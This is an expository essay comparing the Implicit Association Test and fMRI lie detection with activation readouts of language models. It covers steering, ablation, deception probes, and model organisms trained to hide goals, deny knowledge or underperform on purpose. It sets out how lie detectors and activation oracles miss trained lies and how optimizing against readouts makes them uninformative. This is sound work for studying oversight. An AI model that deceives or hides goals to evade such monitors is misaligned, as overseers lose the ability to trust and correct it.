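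OpenAI's limit on incoherent answers protects against steering that breaks the model, but it doesn't keep steering within the range that occurs naturally. OpenAI says in a footnote that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly at strengths that produce misalignment, and that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with further training.

A tester can choose a realistic size for the push by recording the reading in a few thousand ordinary conversations. If the middle 90% of readings run from 1 to 3, the push should move the reading from about 1 to 3, not to 20. The sample needs to include unusual conversations, since readings along the Assistant Axis fell much further in therapy-like talk than in coding help. If behavior changes within this range, the direction matters at levels that occur in real use. If behavior changes only at 20, the experiment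 shows that the model can be made to behave differently, but not that the direction affects its behavior in ordinary use.

### Does the model use the direction without help?

To find out whether a model depends on a direction, researchers remove it from the activations and see whether the behavior disappears. They call this ablation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the trait direction was (0.6, 0.8) and a response with activation (2, 1) had a score of 2.0. Ablation subtracts 2.0 times the direction:

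(2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. But in that example, the reserved responses averaged −0.2 and the outgoing ones 4.8, so setting the score to zero makes every response about as reserved as the reserved examples. Ablation can therefore push responses strongly in one direction. Setting the score to its ordinary average instead would remove the variation without moving the typical response.

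Ablation also needs random controls. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested removal on two sets of 50 prompts. The behavior under study appeared in 21 and 23 of the unmodified model's answers, and in 19 and 23 after the researchers removed a random direction. The random removal did affect the model, since it changed the wording of 42 and 44 answers, but the behavior survived. The researchers also found the real direction twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean that they pointed the same way).

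*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a stricter control for a direction linked to giving in when a user pushes back. It ablates both a direction that passed a validation check and one that failed. If removing the failed direction changed the behavior, the procedure would be disturbing the model in some general way. Ablation can also alter the model's first answer, so the comparison includes only questions the model answered correctly both with and without ablation.

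### Blocking the path

The strongest test combines removal with something that normally changes the behavior. Forscher and colleagues had to infer mediation from correlations because they could not hold people's associations fixed during a procedure. Researchers can do the equivalent with a language model.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did so with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first step was to find a small set of directions for a reckless persona. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical both times, differences in length or tone could not affect the directions, as they can when a model writes two different responses. About 82% of what the persona directions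 shared across four subjects lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style, so some overlap with style remained.

Nadaf then trained the model on harmful material while removing these directions from its activations at every step. None of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% when the directions were left in. Removing the same number of random directions did not prevent the misalignment. Nadaf also added the directions to the original model, and the share of misaligned answers rose to 45.4% as they were added more strongly. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

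This is much better evidence of mediation than any IAT study has produced, because Nadaf blocked the supposed path instead of estimating its strength. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior that the training was meant to teach. The directions may carry a narrow lesson over to other subjects, as Nadaf's account implies, or the model may have had no lesson to carry over. All the results also come from a single model.

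The experiment explains a change that training caused, but it doesn't explain why an ordinary model flatters one user and not another. To study those ordinary differences, a tester could hold the activation along the flattery direction at its average through thousands of normal conversations and measure how much the variance in flattery falls. If it fell by a tenth, the direction would account for about a tenth of the ordinary variance, although other parts of the model might compensate and make the direction's role look smaller.

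Activation readouts have a clear advantage over implicit measures because researchers can run such tests. After more than twenty years, psychologists still disagree about whether the associations behind the IAT affect behavior at all, while AI researchers can set the measured quantity, remove it and compare the results with those for a random direction in the same conversation. But a tester who knows that a direction can drive a behavior doesn't yet know how much a small difference in readings matters. If one version of a model reads slightly higher for deceit than another, someone still has to check whether it deceives people more often.

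## Tests with known answers: detecting lies from brain scans and activations

Psychologists have never been able to check IAT scores against known answers, because no one can look up how prejudiced a person really is. Lies are easier to check. If a researcher gives someone a playing card and tells them to deny having it, the researcher knows the denial is false and can count how often a detector catches it. Brain researchers have tested lie detectors this way since the early 2000s, and AI researchers now do the same with activation readouts. A good result means little unless the researcher's labels are right and the lies differ from the truths only in being lies, and both conditions are hard to meet.

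### How a brain scan becomes a lie detector

fMRI tracks blood flow, not the firing of nerve cells. Blood rich in oxygen has slightly different magnetic properties from blood that has given up its oxygen, and the scanner picks up the difference a few seconds after part of the brain starts working harder. It does so for each of many thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels.

In a typical experiment, volunteers lie on some trials and tell the truth on others. Researchers average each voxel's signal over the lies and over the truths, then subtract one average from the other to get a map called a contrast. To judge a single person or answer, they can train a classifier, which learns a weight for each voxel from labeled scans. The classifier scores a new scan by multiplying each voxel's signal by its weight and adding up the results. Projecting a model's activations onto a trait direction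 uses the same arithmetic.

The first accuracy figures for individuals were high. In 2005, Langleben and colleagues had volunteers deny holding one playing card and admit to holding another, and classified single answers correctly 78% of the time. A later machine-learning analysis of the same data reached 88%. Also in 2005, Kozel and colleagues told volunteers to "steal" either a ring or a watch and then deny taking anything. They identified the stolen object from the scans for about 90% of a second group, whose data had not been used to build the method. In 2006, two companies began selling lie detection scans.

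Both lines of work had problems. In Langleben's task, volunteers told the truth with a button they rarely pressed and lied with one they pressed often, so the classifier may have learned to recognize rare button presses. Kozel's team later ran a second mock crime with people their method had already classified correctly. The method detected everyone who had committed the crime, but it also flagged 67% of those who hadn't.

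### Activity with more than one cause

Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex and the insula tend to be more active when people lie on instruction than when they tell the truth, though no region shows the difference in every experiment. It is tempting to work backward and conclude that someone with this activity is lying. The psychologist Russell Poldrack analyzed this step, called reverse inference, in 2006. He used the example of Broca's area, a region long associated with language. In a database of published experiments, about 19% of the comparisons that involved language reported activity there, but so did about 8.5% of the others. Suppose that, before the scan, a task is as likely as not to involve language. After a scan shows activity in Broca's area, the probability that it does is

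0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085) = 0.69.

Activity in even a textbook language region raises the estimated probability that a person is processing language only from 50% to 69%. Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is safe only if the region rarely responds to anything else. But the regions linked to lying also respond when people pay attention, remember something or hold back a response.

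Two experiments show how this affects lie detection. Hakun and colleagues had three volunteers choose a number and later scanned them while numbers appeared on a screen. All three showed more prefrontal and parietal activity for the chosen number, both when they denied having chosen it and when they only watched. Gamer and colleagues had people memorize a banknote and a playing card, then scanned them while they looked at these and other items without answering questions. The memorized items activated the same prefrontal and insula regions that earlier studies had linked to lying. A detector based on such activity might flag an innocent witness for recognizing a stolen watch.

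A brain scan might also miss a practiced liar, such as someone who expected questions about a crime and rehearsed the answers. In one early study, memorized lies produced less activity than fresh ones in every region linked to deception except one associated with retrieving memories.

### A control task without lies

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, measured how much of a classifier's success came from processes other than lying. Thirty-three volunteers played two games in a brain scanner. On each trial they saw two ways to divide some money, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for another player, or the reverse. The other player couldn't see the amounts and chose an option based on a message from the volunteer.

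In the deception game, the message was a factual claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game, it was only a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". A volunteer who wanted the larger share therefore had to lie in the first game but not in the second. No one told the volunteers to lie. They sent the selfish message 54.6% of the time when it was a lie and 61.9% of the time when it wasn't.

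Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on 32 people's scans from the deception game and tested it on the remaining person, repeating this for all 33. It distinguished the average scan of a person's lies from the average scan of their truths 78.8% of the time. They then applied it to the control game, which contained no lies, and it distinguished selfish messages from generous ones 69.7% of the time. The difference between the two rates amounts to about three people and could easily be due to chance (p = .45).

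On single messages, the classifier's AUC was .566 for lies and .554 for selfish messages in the control game. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truth, so guessing gives .5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The classifier was therefore barely better than guessing on any one message, and most of what it detected could have been selfishness.

Lee and colleagues then gave the classifier a second training goal, which was to perform at chance on the control game. They found the pattern of brain activity that went with selfish choices there and subtracted that pattern from the classifier's weights. Two voxels are enough to show how this works. Suppose the weights are (2, 1), and a selfish choice in the control game raises both signals equally, a pattern of (1, 1). The weights contain this pattern 1.5 times, since (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (1² + 1²)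 = 1.5. Subtracting it gives

(2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5).

A selfish choice now adds 0.5 to the score through one voxel and subtracts 0.5 through the other, so the score stays the same. Only a signal that affects the two voxels differently can change the score. This is the same calculation as ablation, applied to the detector's weights instead of a model's activations.

The corrected classifier was almost as good as the original at detecting lies (an AUC of .560), and its scores no longer correlated with selfishness in the control game. It distinguished lies from selfish but honest messages slightly better than chance, with an AUC of .533. The original classifier and three other correction methods did no better than chance. Some brain regions, including part of the visual cortex, lost all their predictive power after the correction, while the superior frontal gyrus kept some.

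An AUC of .533 is far too low for judging individual statements, but it is evidence that the scans contain some signal beyond selfishness. That signal could be unease rather than deception, since people may feel more uneasy about lying than about being selfish. A signal of unease would remain after the correction but would not reveal a liar who feels none.

All of these volunteers cooperated with the test. Ganis and colleagues (2011) detected deception in 100% of their volunteers, but in only 33% when the volunteers used covert countermeasures. Hsu and colleagues (2019) found a smaller effect. Countermeasures significantly reduced accuracy when the analysis focused on selected brain regions, but not when it used the whole brain, where accuracy was fairly low even without countermeasures.

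### Lie detectors for language models

Researchers can build an activation readout, or probe, to separate a model's lies from its honest statements. For example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had a model produce the same factual statements after being told to be honest and after being told to be dishonest. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations at the words of the statements. Because the wording was identical, as in Nadaf's persona experiment, the classifier had to use whatever the instruction had changed inside the model.

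They then tested the probe on other kinds of deception, such as a simulated trading agent that hides insider trading from its boss. They set the threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary requests would trigger an alarm, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of the deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

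Probes of this kind did much worse on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses written by four open models, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on most of the collection's seven datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions were close to chance at the 1% threshold. The hardest dataset contains cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although tests show that it knows. There, the standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of .12, so it usually gave honest answers higher lie scores than lies. A similar probe at a middle layer ranked the answers well, but it still flagged none of the lies at the 1% threshold.

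Small choices in building a probe can greatly affect how well it works. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the standing instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, far more than the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens. Probes also did better when researchers matched them to a particular type of deception, which suggests that no single direction represents all lies.

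### The same sentence, true and false

Al Zami and colleagues also tested a trait direction for deception, built by having each model play deceptive and honest roles. In some of the deceptive roles, the character knew an answer but denied it. In three of the four models, this direction at the middle layer ranked lies across Liars' Bench better than probes trained on a single dataset.

For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in the hazardous-question dataset were claims not to know the answer. A rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge would have an AUC of .916 without using any activations. The researchers therefore narrowed the test to replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, directions built from role-play did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen, so the role-play directions had mostly been detecting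 the words of a denial.

The researchers then tried to detect knowledge instead. They put 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer into the same template, and wrote the same denial after each one. The average difference in activations between the two sets gave them a "knowledge direction". It separated true denials from identically worded false ones in two models, did so narrowly in a third, and failed in the fourth.

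This controls for the wording of the reply but not for the questions. A program given only the questions could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly track what kind of question came before the denial. The researchers built a second set of more closely matched questions, and the direction from that set met all the criteria they had fixed in advance. The questions alone were still enough to tell the groups apart 86% of the time. None of the six detectors they evaluated caught half of the lies in any model at thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers.

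### When lying means obeying

In most brain studies and most training data for probes, the lies are told on instruction, so a detector can succeed by detecting obedience or the instruction itself. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people choose whether to lie. Probe researchers can also set up cases where obedience and truth conflict.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran such a test on existing probes. In one example, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The right answer broke the rule by using round brackets, "(13)", while the wrong answer followed it, "[11]". All but one of the existing probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception, which its makers had built from a single question about whether the model was being deceptive, ranked lies above truths on other tests.

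The same researchers also had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. In the easier version of the test, false answers came after an instruction to play the character, and true answers came after the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could do well just by detecting which instruction the model had been given. In the harder version, both true and false answers came after the instruction to play the character. The table shows the AUC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

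| How the probe was trained | Easier character test | Harder character test | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | .862 | .438 | .170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | .941 | .819 | .393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | .901 | .328 | .141 |
| True and false answers under the same instructions | .906 | .901 | .032 |
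| New probe | .980 | .976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's training data included cases where the instructions required a false answer, so that obeying was no longer a sign of honesty. This goal was similar to Lee and colleagues' second training goal, but the researchers reached it by adding examples instead of correcting the weights afterward. Since they had designed the probe to pass the brackets test, its perfect score there is not very informative. Its score of .976 on the harder character test is more impressive, because its training data contained no such characters.

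Other confounds probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the brackets test and two other tests for confounds almost perfectly, but its AUC on the harder character test was .171. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the ordinary assistant. By that standard, an actor who plays a flat-earther on request is lying. That definition makes sense if the aim is to protect users from false information, but it isn't what most people mean by lying.

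False alarms are a related problem. *Position* (2026) tested Goldowsky-Dill's probes on responses that looked deceptive but weren't, such as sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers in a game, role-play as characters like a medieval peasant, and translations of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged them. A detector used on a novelist's conversations with a chatbot could therefore produce many false alarms.

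Instructed lies may also be easier to detect than unprompted ones. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUC of .94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and .98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. These figures combined instructed and unprompted lies, which hid how poorly the detector did on the unprompted ones. It separated instructed lies from the truth almost perfectly, but at its actual threshold it flagged only 9% of the unprompted lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. The researchers note that the missed lies were subtle, so they may have been hard to detect for reasons unrelated to the lack of an instruction.

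### Is the model lying at all?

A volunteer who denies holding a card knows they are holding it, but researchers have to establish what a language model believes before they can label its statement a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to give someone a false belief for some purpose.

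One difficulty is that a false statement can be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime before, without any idea of what its owner will think. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to mislead them. Changing what the listener knows, as Shkolnikov did in the guessing games, can help distinguish a reflex from a lie.

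Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. One widely used honesty test tells the model that it is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House and must report to the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its "ramrod straight" posture in stage directions, then assured the president that everything was secure. This would count as a lie on the test, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was most likely to write such prompts, AI researchers were among its most common guesses.

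Instructions can also change what a model appears to believe. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise, even after they invited it to drop the role. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. When told that it was Qwen, Gemini may have been sincerely mistaken.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by trying only to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reasons for making them. They then don't need to prove an intention to deceive, but they still need to know what the model believes in that conversation. Asking it won't settle the matter if it is keeping up a lie.

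### Models with a planted secret

Another way to get known answers is to train a secret into a model. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Those models might have learned only to produce certain answers.

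So the researchers trained 13 new models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One kind believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning often mentioned the belief, and the researchers kept only answers where it did. They also tested for the belief indirectly, for example by asking for a French translation of a sentence about the user's day, in which the verbs and adjectives depend on the speaker's gender. In new situations like this, models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it 60% of the time if they were trained from the older version of Qwen and 78% if they were trained from the newer one.

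The table compares detectors' balanced accuracy on instructed lies and on these trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements labeled honest, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
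| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

A judge model that read the written reasoning reached 82% on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only the lies that the reasoning revealed.

The training or the kind of secret could have caused the drop. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues instructed models without that training to keep the same gender secret. The first and third detectors still did poorly, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether it comes from training or instructions. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 85% on the instructed version, so the training probably caused its decline.

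Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of these secrets and on an eighth secret that they added. They trained larger probes, which read many layers and tokens at once, on 163,016 conversations. In nearly all of these, the falsehood was evident from the conversation itself. They then asked the models about hidden goals and compared false denials with honest ones.

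In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, and the denial was true for only one of them. With the written reasoning removed, the conversations did not show which denial was false, but a probe separated the two with an AUC of .995. The AUC was between .904 and .997 for five of the eight models, and it was .81 and .83 for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender.

Despite these results, it isn't clear that reading activations adds much. The researchers applied the probes to the model's answer to a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They also tried a simpler method, comparing the model's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes". That method had a median AUC of .913, compared with .908 for one of the strongest probes. A tester who can see these probabilities could therefore do about as well by asking the follow-up question and comparing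 them. The researchers also kept only lies that a judge could recognize from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the judge didn't find suspicious, so the test probably left out the hardest cases.

The remaining model, which had learned to do badly on math questions in English, had an AUC of only .63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked. When they added an example of the bad behavior to the conversation, the AUC rose to .93, which supports their view. A similar question arose with their own model, which promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers only. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not believe it has the goal.

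Both explanations are plausible, but once a poor score counts as evidence that the label was wrong, the answers are no longer known in advance. The researchers would need evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on any lie detector, as the French translations provide independent evidence about gender.

Cooney and colleagues also did not train their models to evade the detectors, which would be the counterpart to using countermeasures in a brain scan. Optimizing a model against a readout can make the readout uninformative.

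### Asking another model to read the activations

A probe detects one thing, such as whether a statement is a lie. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. The training used about a million examples, with tasks such as describing a model's instructions or guessing the words that came before a set of activations. The answers could be checked against secrets that had been planted in the models being read.

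One set of 20 models had learned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word didn't appear in the text whose activations the oracle received. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. On models that followed hidden coded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, it also matched or beat methods that rely only on talking to the model. These are advances, especially since the oracles had not been trained on activations from models with planted secrets. But the oracle missed the secret word about four times in five, so its failure to find a secret can't show that a model has none.

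*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might also answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations. Its answer would then reveal no more than reading the conversation would. Tests where the secret is missing from the text help to rule this out.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training oracles directly on models that were keeping a secret word made the oracles worse at naming that word, though the researchers had expected them to improve. A simple linear classifier could still find the word, even inside the oracle itself, so the training had suppressed the report without removing the information. When an oracle finds nothing, the tester therefore also has to check whether it has learned to report that kind of thing.

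### Do planted traits resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a trait with a short course of training on a single subject, whereas a trait that emerged by itself would come out of long and varied training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models with planted traits to those of the original models on unrelated text. An automated investigator could often tell from the differences what the training had been for. The traces were much stronger than those of ordinary chat training, so a readout that finds a planted trait might miss a natural one. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar with their models that kept a secret word, using ordinary chat for 90% of the training data.

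The way researchers plant a trait also affects how easy it is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secret political loyalties. An automated investigator found the behavior more often in models that had learned it from invented documents than in models that had learned it from example conversations.

Narrow training can also make a trait harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 small models, each with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. They retrained each model to follow the same rule with a different method. The original models followed their rules but had lost some general ability, scoring 14% lower than the unmodified model in ordinary conversation. One readout, which shows what words a model's activations point toward partway through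 its layers, improved most in the models that regained the most ability. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the same readout found the planted quirk more easily in those that scored higher on general knowledge (a correlation of .76).

A planted trait can be unusually easy to find because the training left a strong trace, or unusually hard to find because the training damaged the model, so the detection rate from one planted model could be too high or too low. A tester could plant the same trait in several ways, measure how much ability each model lost, and report the range of detection rates. For a trait that matters for safety, the lowest rate is the most useful, because nobody knows which kind of training a natural trait would resemble.

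## Use on individuals: test feedback, court evidence and audits of AI models

A detection rate describes a whole set of cases, but a person who has just taken a test, a judge trying a defendant or a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know about one case. Psychologists and brain researchers have already faced this problem, because the public, employers and lawyers adopted their measures early.

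### What Project Implicit told its visitors

Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji introduced the IAT to the press in Seattle in 1998. They had the audience sort names and words by tapping their left or right knee, and people took about twice as long when Black names and pleasant words called for a tap on the same knee. The University of Washington's press release for the event, *Roots of unconscious prejudice affect 90 to 95 percent of people*, announced a website where anyone could measure their own "unconscious levels" of prejudice.

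By late 2023, visitors to that site, Project Implicit, had completed more than 40 million IATs, according to Kate Ratliff and Colin Tucker Smith's *The Implicit Association Test* (2024). Ratliff used to run the organization, and Smith sits on its scientific advisory board. At the end of the test, each visitor gets a result such as "a strong automatic preference for Flowers over Insects". On the race test, about 67% of all visitors and 41% of Black visitors score as favoring white people to some degree.

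Ratliff and Smith defended the cut-offs behind these labels in the chapter *Lessons from Two Decades of Project Implicit* (2024). D scores rarely have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the cut-offs of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.65 correspond to effects of at least 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large, so they call the feedback somewhat conservative. Ulrich Schimmack quotes the passage in Replication Index's *Project Implicit* (2026) and objects that those conventions apply to differences between group averages. He is right, because a single visitor's score contains noise that averaging over a group reduces.

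Schimmack's own estimate, that about a fifth of the variance in race IAT scores is valid, gives a sense of how often the feedback misleads. A score with that much valid variance correlates with the real attitude at √0.2 = .45. If both follow bell curves, the share of people whom the test puts on the wrong side of the average is

arccos(.45) / π = 0.35.

So about 35% of people would land on the wrong side, compared with 50% by coin toss. Defenders of the IAT would put the valid share of the variance higher, which would lower the error rate. If half the variance were valid, the rate would be 25%.

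### How the wording changed

Project Implicit's older *FAQs* gave the example of Germans who say they like Turks but whose IAT scores suggest otherwise, and described such people as "unaware of their implicit negativity". Ratliff and Smith no longer defend this claim. They accept that people have some awareness of their biases, partly because people can predict their own scores, and that no existing measure could prove that an effect is entirely outside awareness. In their chapter, they write that Project Implicit has dropped the word "unconscious" from its talks and teaching materials. The preferred term is now "active awareness", which allows that someone may simply not have thought about their biases.

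The change is only partial. Project Implicit's *About the IAT* still describes the test as a tool for thinking about "unconscious biases", and the organization's other website still describes associations that people "might be unwilling or unable to report". Schimmack searched the site for "active awareness" and found nothing relevant, though *About the IAT* tells readers that they may associate math with bad things "without being actively aware of it".

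Project Implicit's warnings against using the IAT to judge individuals have become firmer. Its pages are undated, but their content makes the order fairly clear. In what looks like the earliest version of its *Ethical Considerations*, Project Implicit accepted people using an IAT to make decisions about themselves, which it compared to reading tea leaves, and asked for "careful consideration" before using the test on others. In a later version, it opposed both uses "at this stage in its development". Its current advice, also titled *Ethical Considerations*, is that the IAT "cannot and should not" be used for diagnosis or selection, such as hiring people or choosing jurors. It cites the test's low reliability and compares the score to a blood pressure reading, which can change with stress or coffee.

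In its older *FAQs*, Project Implicit told visitors who got two different results that they might be giving the test "more credit than it deserves", and suggested repeating it, averaging the results, and calling them inconclusive if they varied widely. It now lists possible explanations, including that the test "is not working well", and says scientists disagree about which is right. The new answer is more candid about the science but less useful to someone with two conflicting scores. Project Implicit also warns that one IAT is unlikely to predict what one person will do on one occasion, though the test can predict a group's average behavior.

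Before starting, visitors must also accept a disclaimer in Project Implicit's *Preliminary Information* that the universities and researchers involved "make no claims about the validity" of the interpretations visitors will receive.

Project Implicit's advisory board regularly reconsiders whether the site should give people their scores, and so far it has always decided to continue. Replication Index questions whether researchers who depend on visitors for data can judge this impartially. Schimmack asked Brian Nosek, one of the founders, for the study's ethics protocol and received one from 2006, the only version Nosek could find. According to Schimmack, it anticipates that results may surprise or worry people but doesn't mention the test's limited reliability.

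Jost (2019) defends the feedback in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*. He argues that critics wrongly compare the IAT to a clinical diagnosis, and that whether people should learn about their implicit attitudes is a question of moral and political values. Nobody loses a job over a score on the website, but feedback that states a visitor's preference and its strength is still a claim about that visitor, and values can't settle whether it is true.

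### From the website to the training room

Employers and medical schools mostly use the IAT in training, either to convince people that they have biases or to check whether a course has reduced them. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* describes both uses in the health professions and warns that the test is not useful for labeling individuals as sexist or racist. *The Implicit Association Test in health professions education* (Sukhera, Wodzinski and colleagues, 2019) reviews 38 articles. In one project, 3,547 students at 49 medical schools took an IAT in their first and last semesters. Ohio State University's page about hiring, *Implicit Association Test*, recommends the IAT as a "key assessment tool" for learning about one's own biases.

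Using the IAT to judge a training course is risky. Ratliff and Smith imagine a human resources team that takes an IAT on gender stereotypes, completes a training program and scores lower afterward. Scores tend to drift toward zero on a second test even if nothing happens in between, so the team would need a comparison group that skipped the program. They also suggest measuring what the course taught, such as how people conduct interviews after a course on fair interviewing. Forscher and colleagues found that procedures can lower scores while barely changing behavior, which is another reason to follow this advice.

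Using test feedback in training depends on the feedback being roughly true of each participant. In *About the IAT*, Project Implicit calls its tests "reflective tools, not diagnostic tests" and accepts that they don't predict behavior well. It also advises trainers to have participants think of a recent decision and ask whether implicit bias influenced it. A manager whose score was mostly noise may then reinterpret a fair decision as a biased one. Trainers could teach the general lesson, that common associations can affect judgment, without giving anyone a personal score.

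Demand for this kind of training has fallen. Replication Index reports that Project Implicit's income from services such as training dropped from about $308,000 in 2023 to $86,000 in 2025. Schimmack attributes the drop to companies cutting their spending on diversity programs and sees no sign that scientific criticism contributed. But opponents of such programs have used the scientific caveats. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, cited a 2015 warning by Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek about how often the IAT would misclassify individuals.

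### Can people fake an IAT?

Job applicants and suspects have more reason to fake their scores than visitors to a free website. People can learn to do this on implicit measures, contrary to early hopes. *The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures*, a study of athletes' attitudes to doping, summarizes earlier work in which faking was almost impossible on a first attempt, possible once people knew the format, and more successful when researchers supplied a strategy.

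Success at faking an Implicit Association Test (IAT) seems to depend most on strategy. *The autobiographical IAT* reviews a version meant to reveal which of two accounts of an event a person remembers as true. In one experiment, volunteers committed a mock crime and then tried to look innocent. Many succeeded on their first test, but only if the experimenters had taught them how. Later research found that an algorithm could tell fakers from honest test takers by comparing each person's speed in different parts of the test.

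Faking on an IAT is easier to detect in some people than in others. Röhner, Holden and Schütz (2022), in *IAT faking indices revisited*, reanalyzed data from 750 people who took an extraversion IAT, some honestly and some while faking. People faking introversion used different methods from people faking extraversion, so a check designed for one group can miss the other. In *Lying on the Dissection Table*, classifiers were worse at detecting fakers on IATs than on questionnaires when the fakers had not been taught how to fake. When they had been taught, the reverse was true, by a smaller margin.

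Averaging repeated tests is the usual remedy for noisy scores. According to *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, this can raise the test-retest reliability of IATs to .89, but repetition also makes people better at faking. An employer who tested applicants often enough to get a stable score would also be giving them practice at faking.

### Brain scans in court

The two companies that began selling brain-scan lie detection in 2006, No Lie MRI and Cephos, hoped that courts would accept their results. Defendants who insisted on their innocence were natural customers. They had little to lose from a private scan, since their lawyers could keep a bad result to themselves.

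Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whom federal prosecutors had charged with health care fraud, hired Cephos. The company scanned his brain while he answered two sets of questions about his billing, and its analysis classified him as truthful on one set and deceptive on the other. Its chief executive, Steven Laken, blamed fatigue and scanned him again on the questions he had failed, and he passed. The trial court kept the scans from the jury, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld that decision in September 2012.

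The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* explains the legal grounds. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. Laboratory studies had mostly tested volunteers on something they had done minutes earlier, with nothing at stake, whereas Semrau's scans concerned events from years before, and the method's error rate under those conditions was unknown. At the hearing, Laken acknowledged that such tests often flagged truthful people, as his field's second mock-crime study had already shown. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of misleading the jury or of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The scans had little value as evidence because Laken couldn't say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, and he testified that it was "certainly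 possible" that Semrau had lied on some of the important ones.

A month earlier, in Maryland, Judge Eric Johnson had excluded a scan that Gary Smith wanted to use at his murder trial. Maryland applied the older Frye standard, which requires that scientists in the field generally accept a method, and Johnson found that they did not generally accept this one. The experiment by Ganis and colleagues on covert countermeasures featured prominently in the case.

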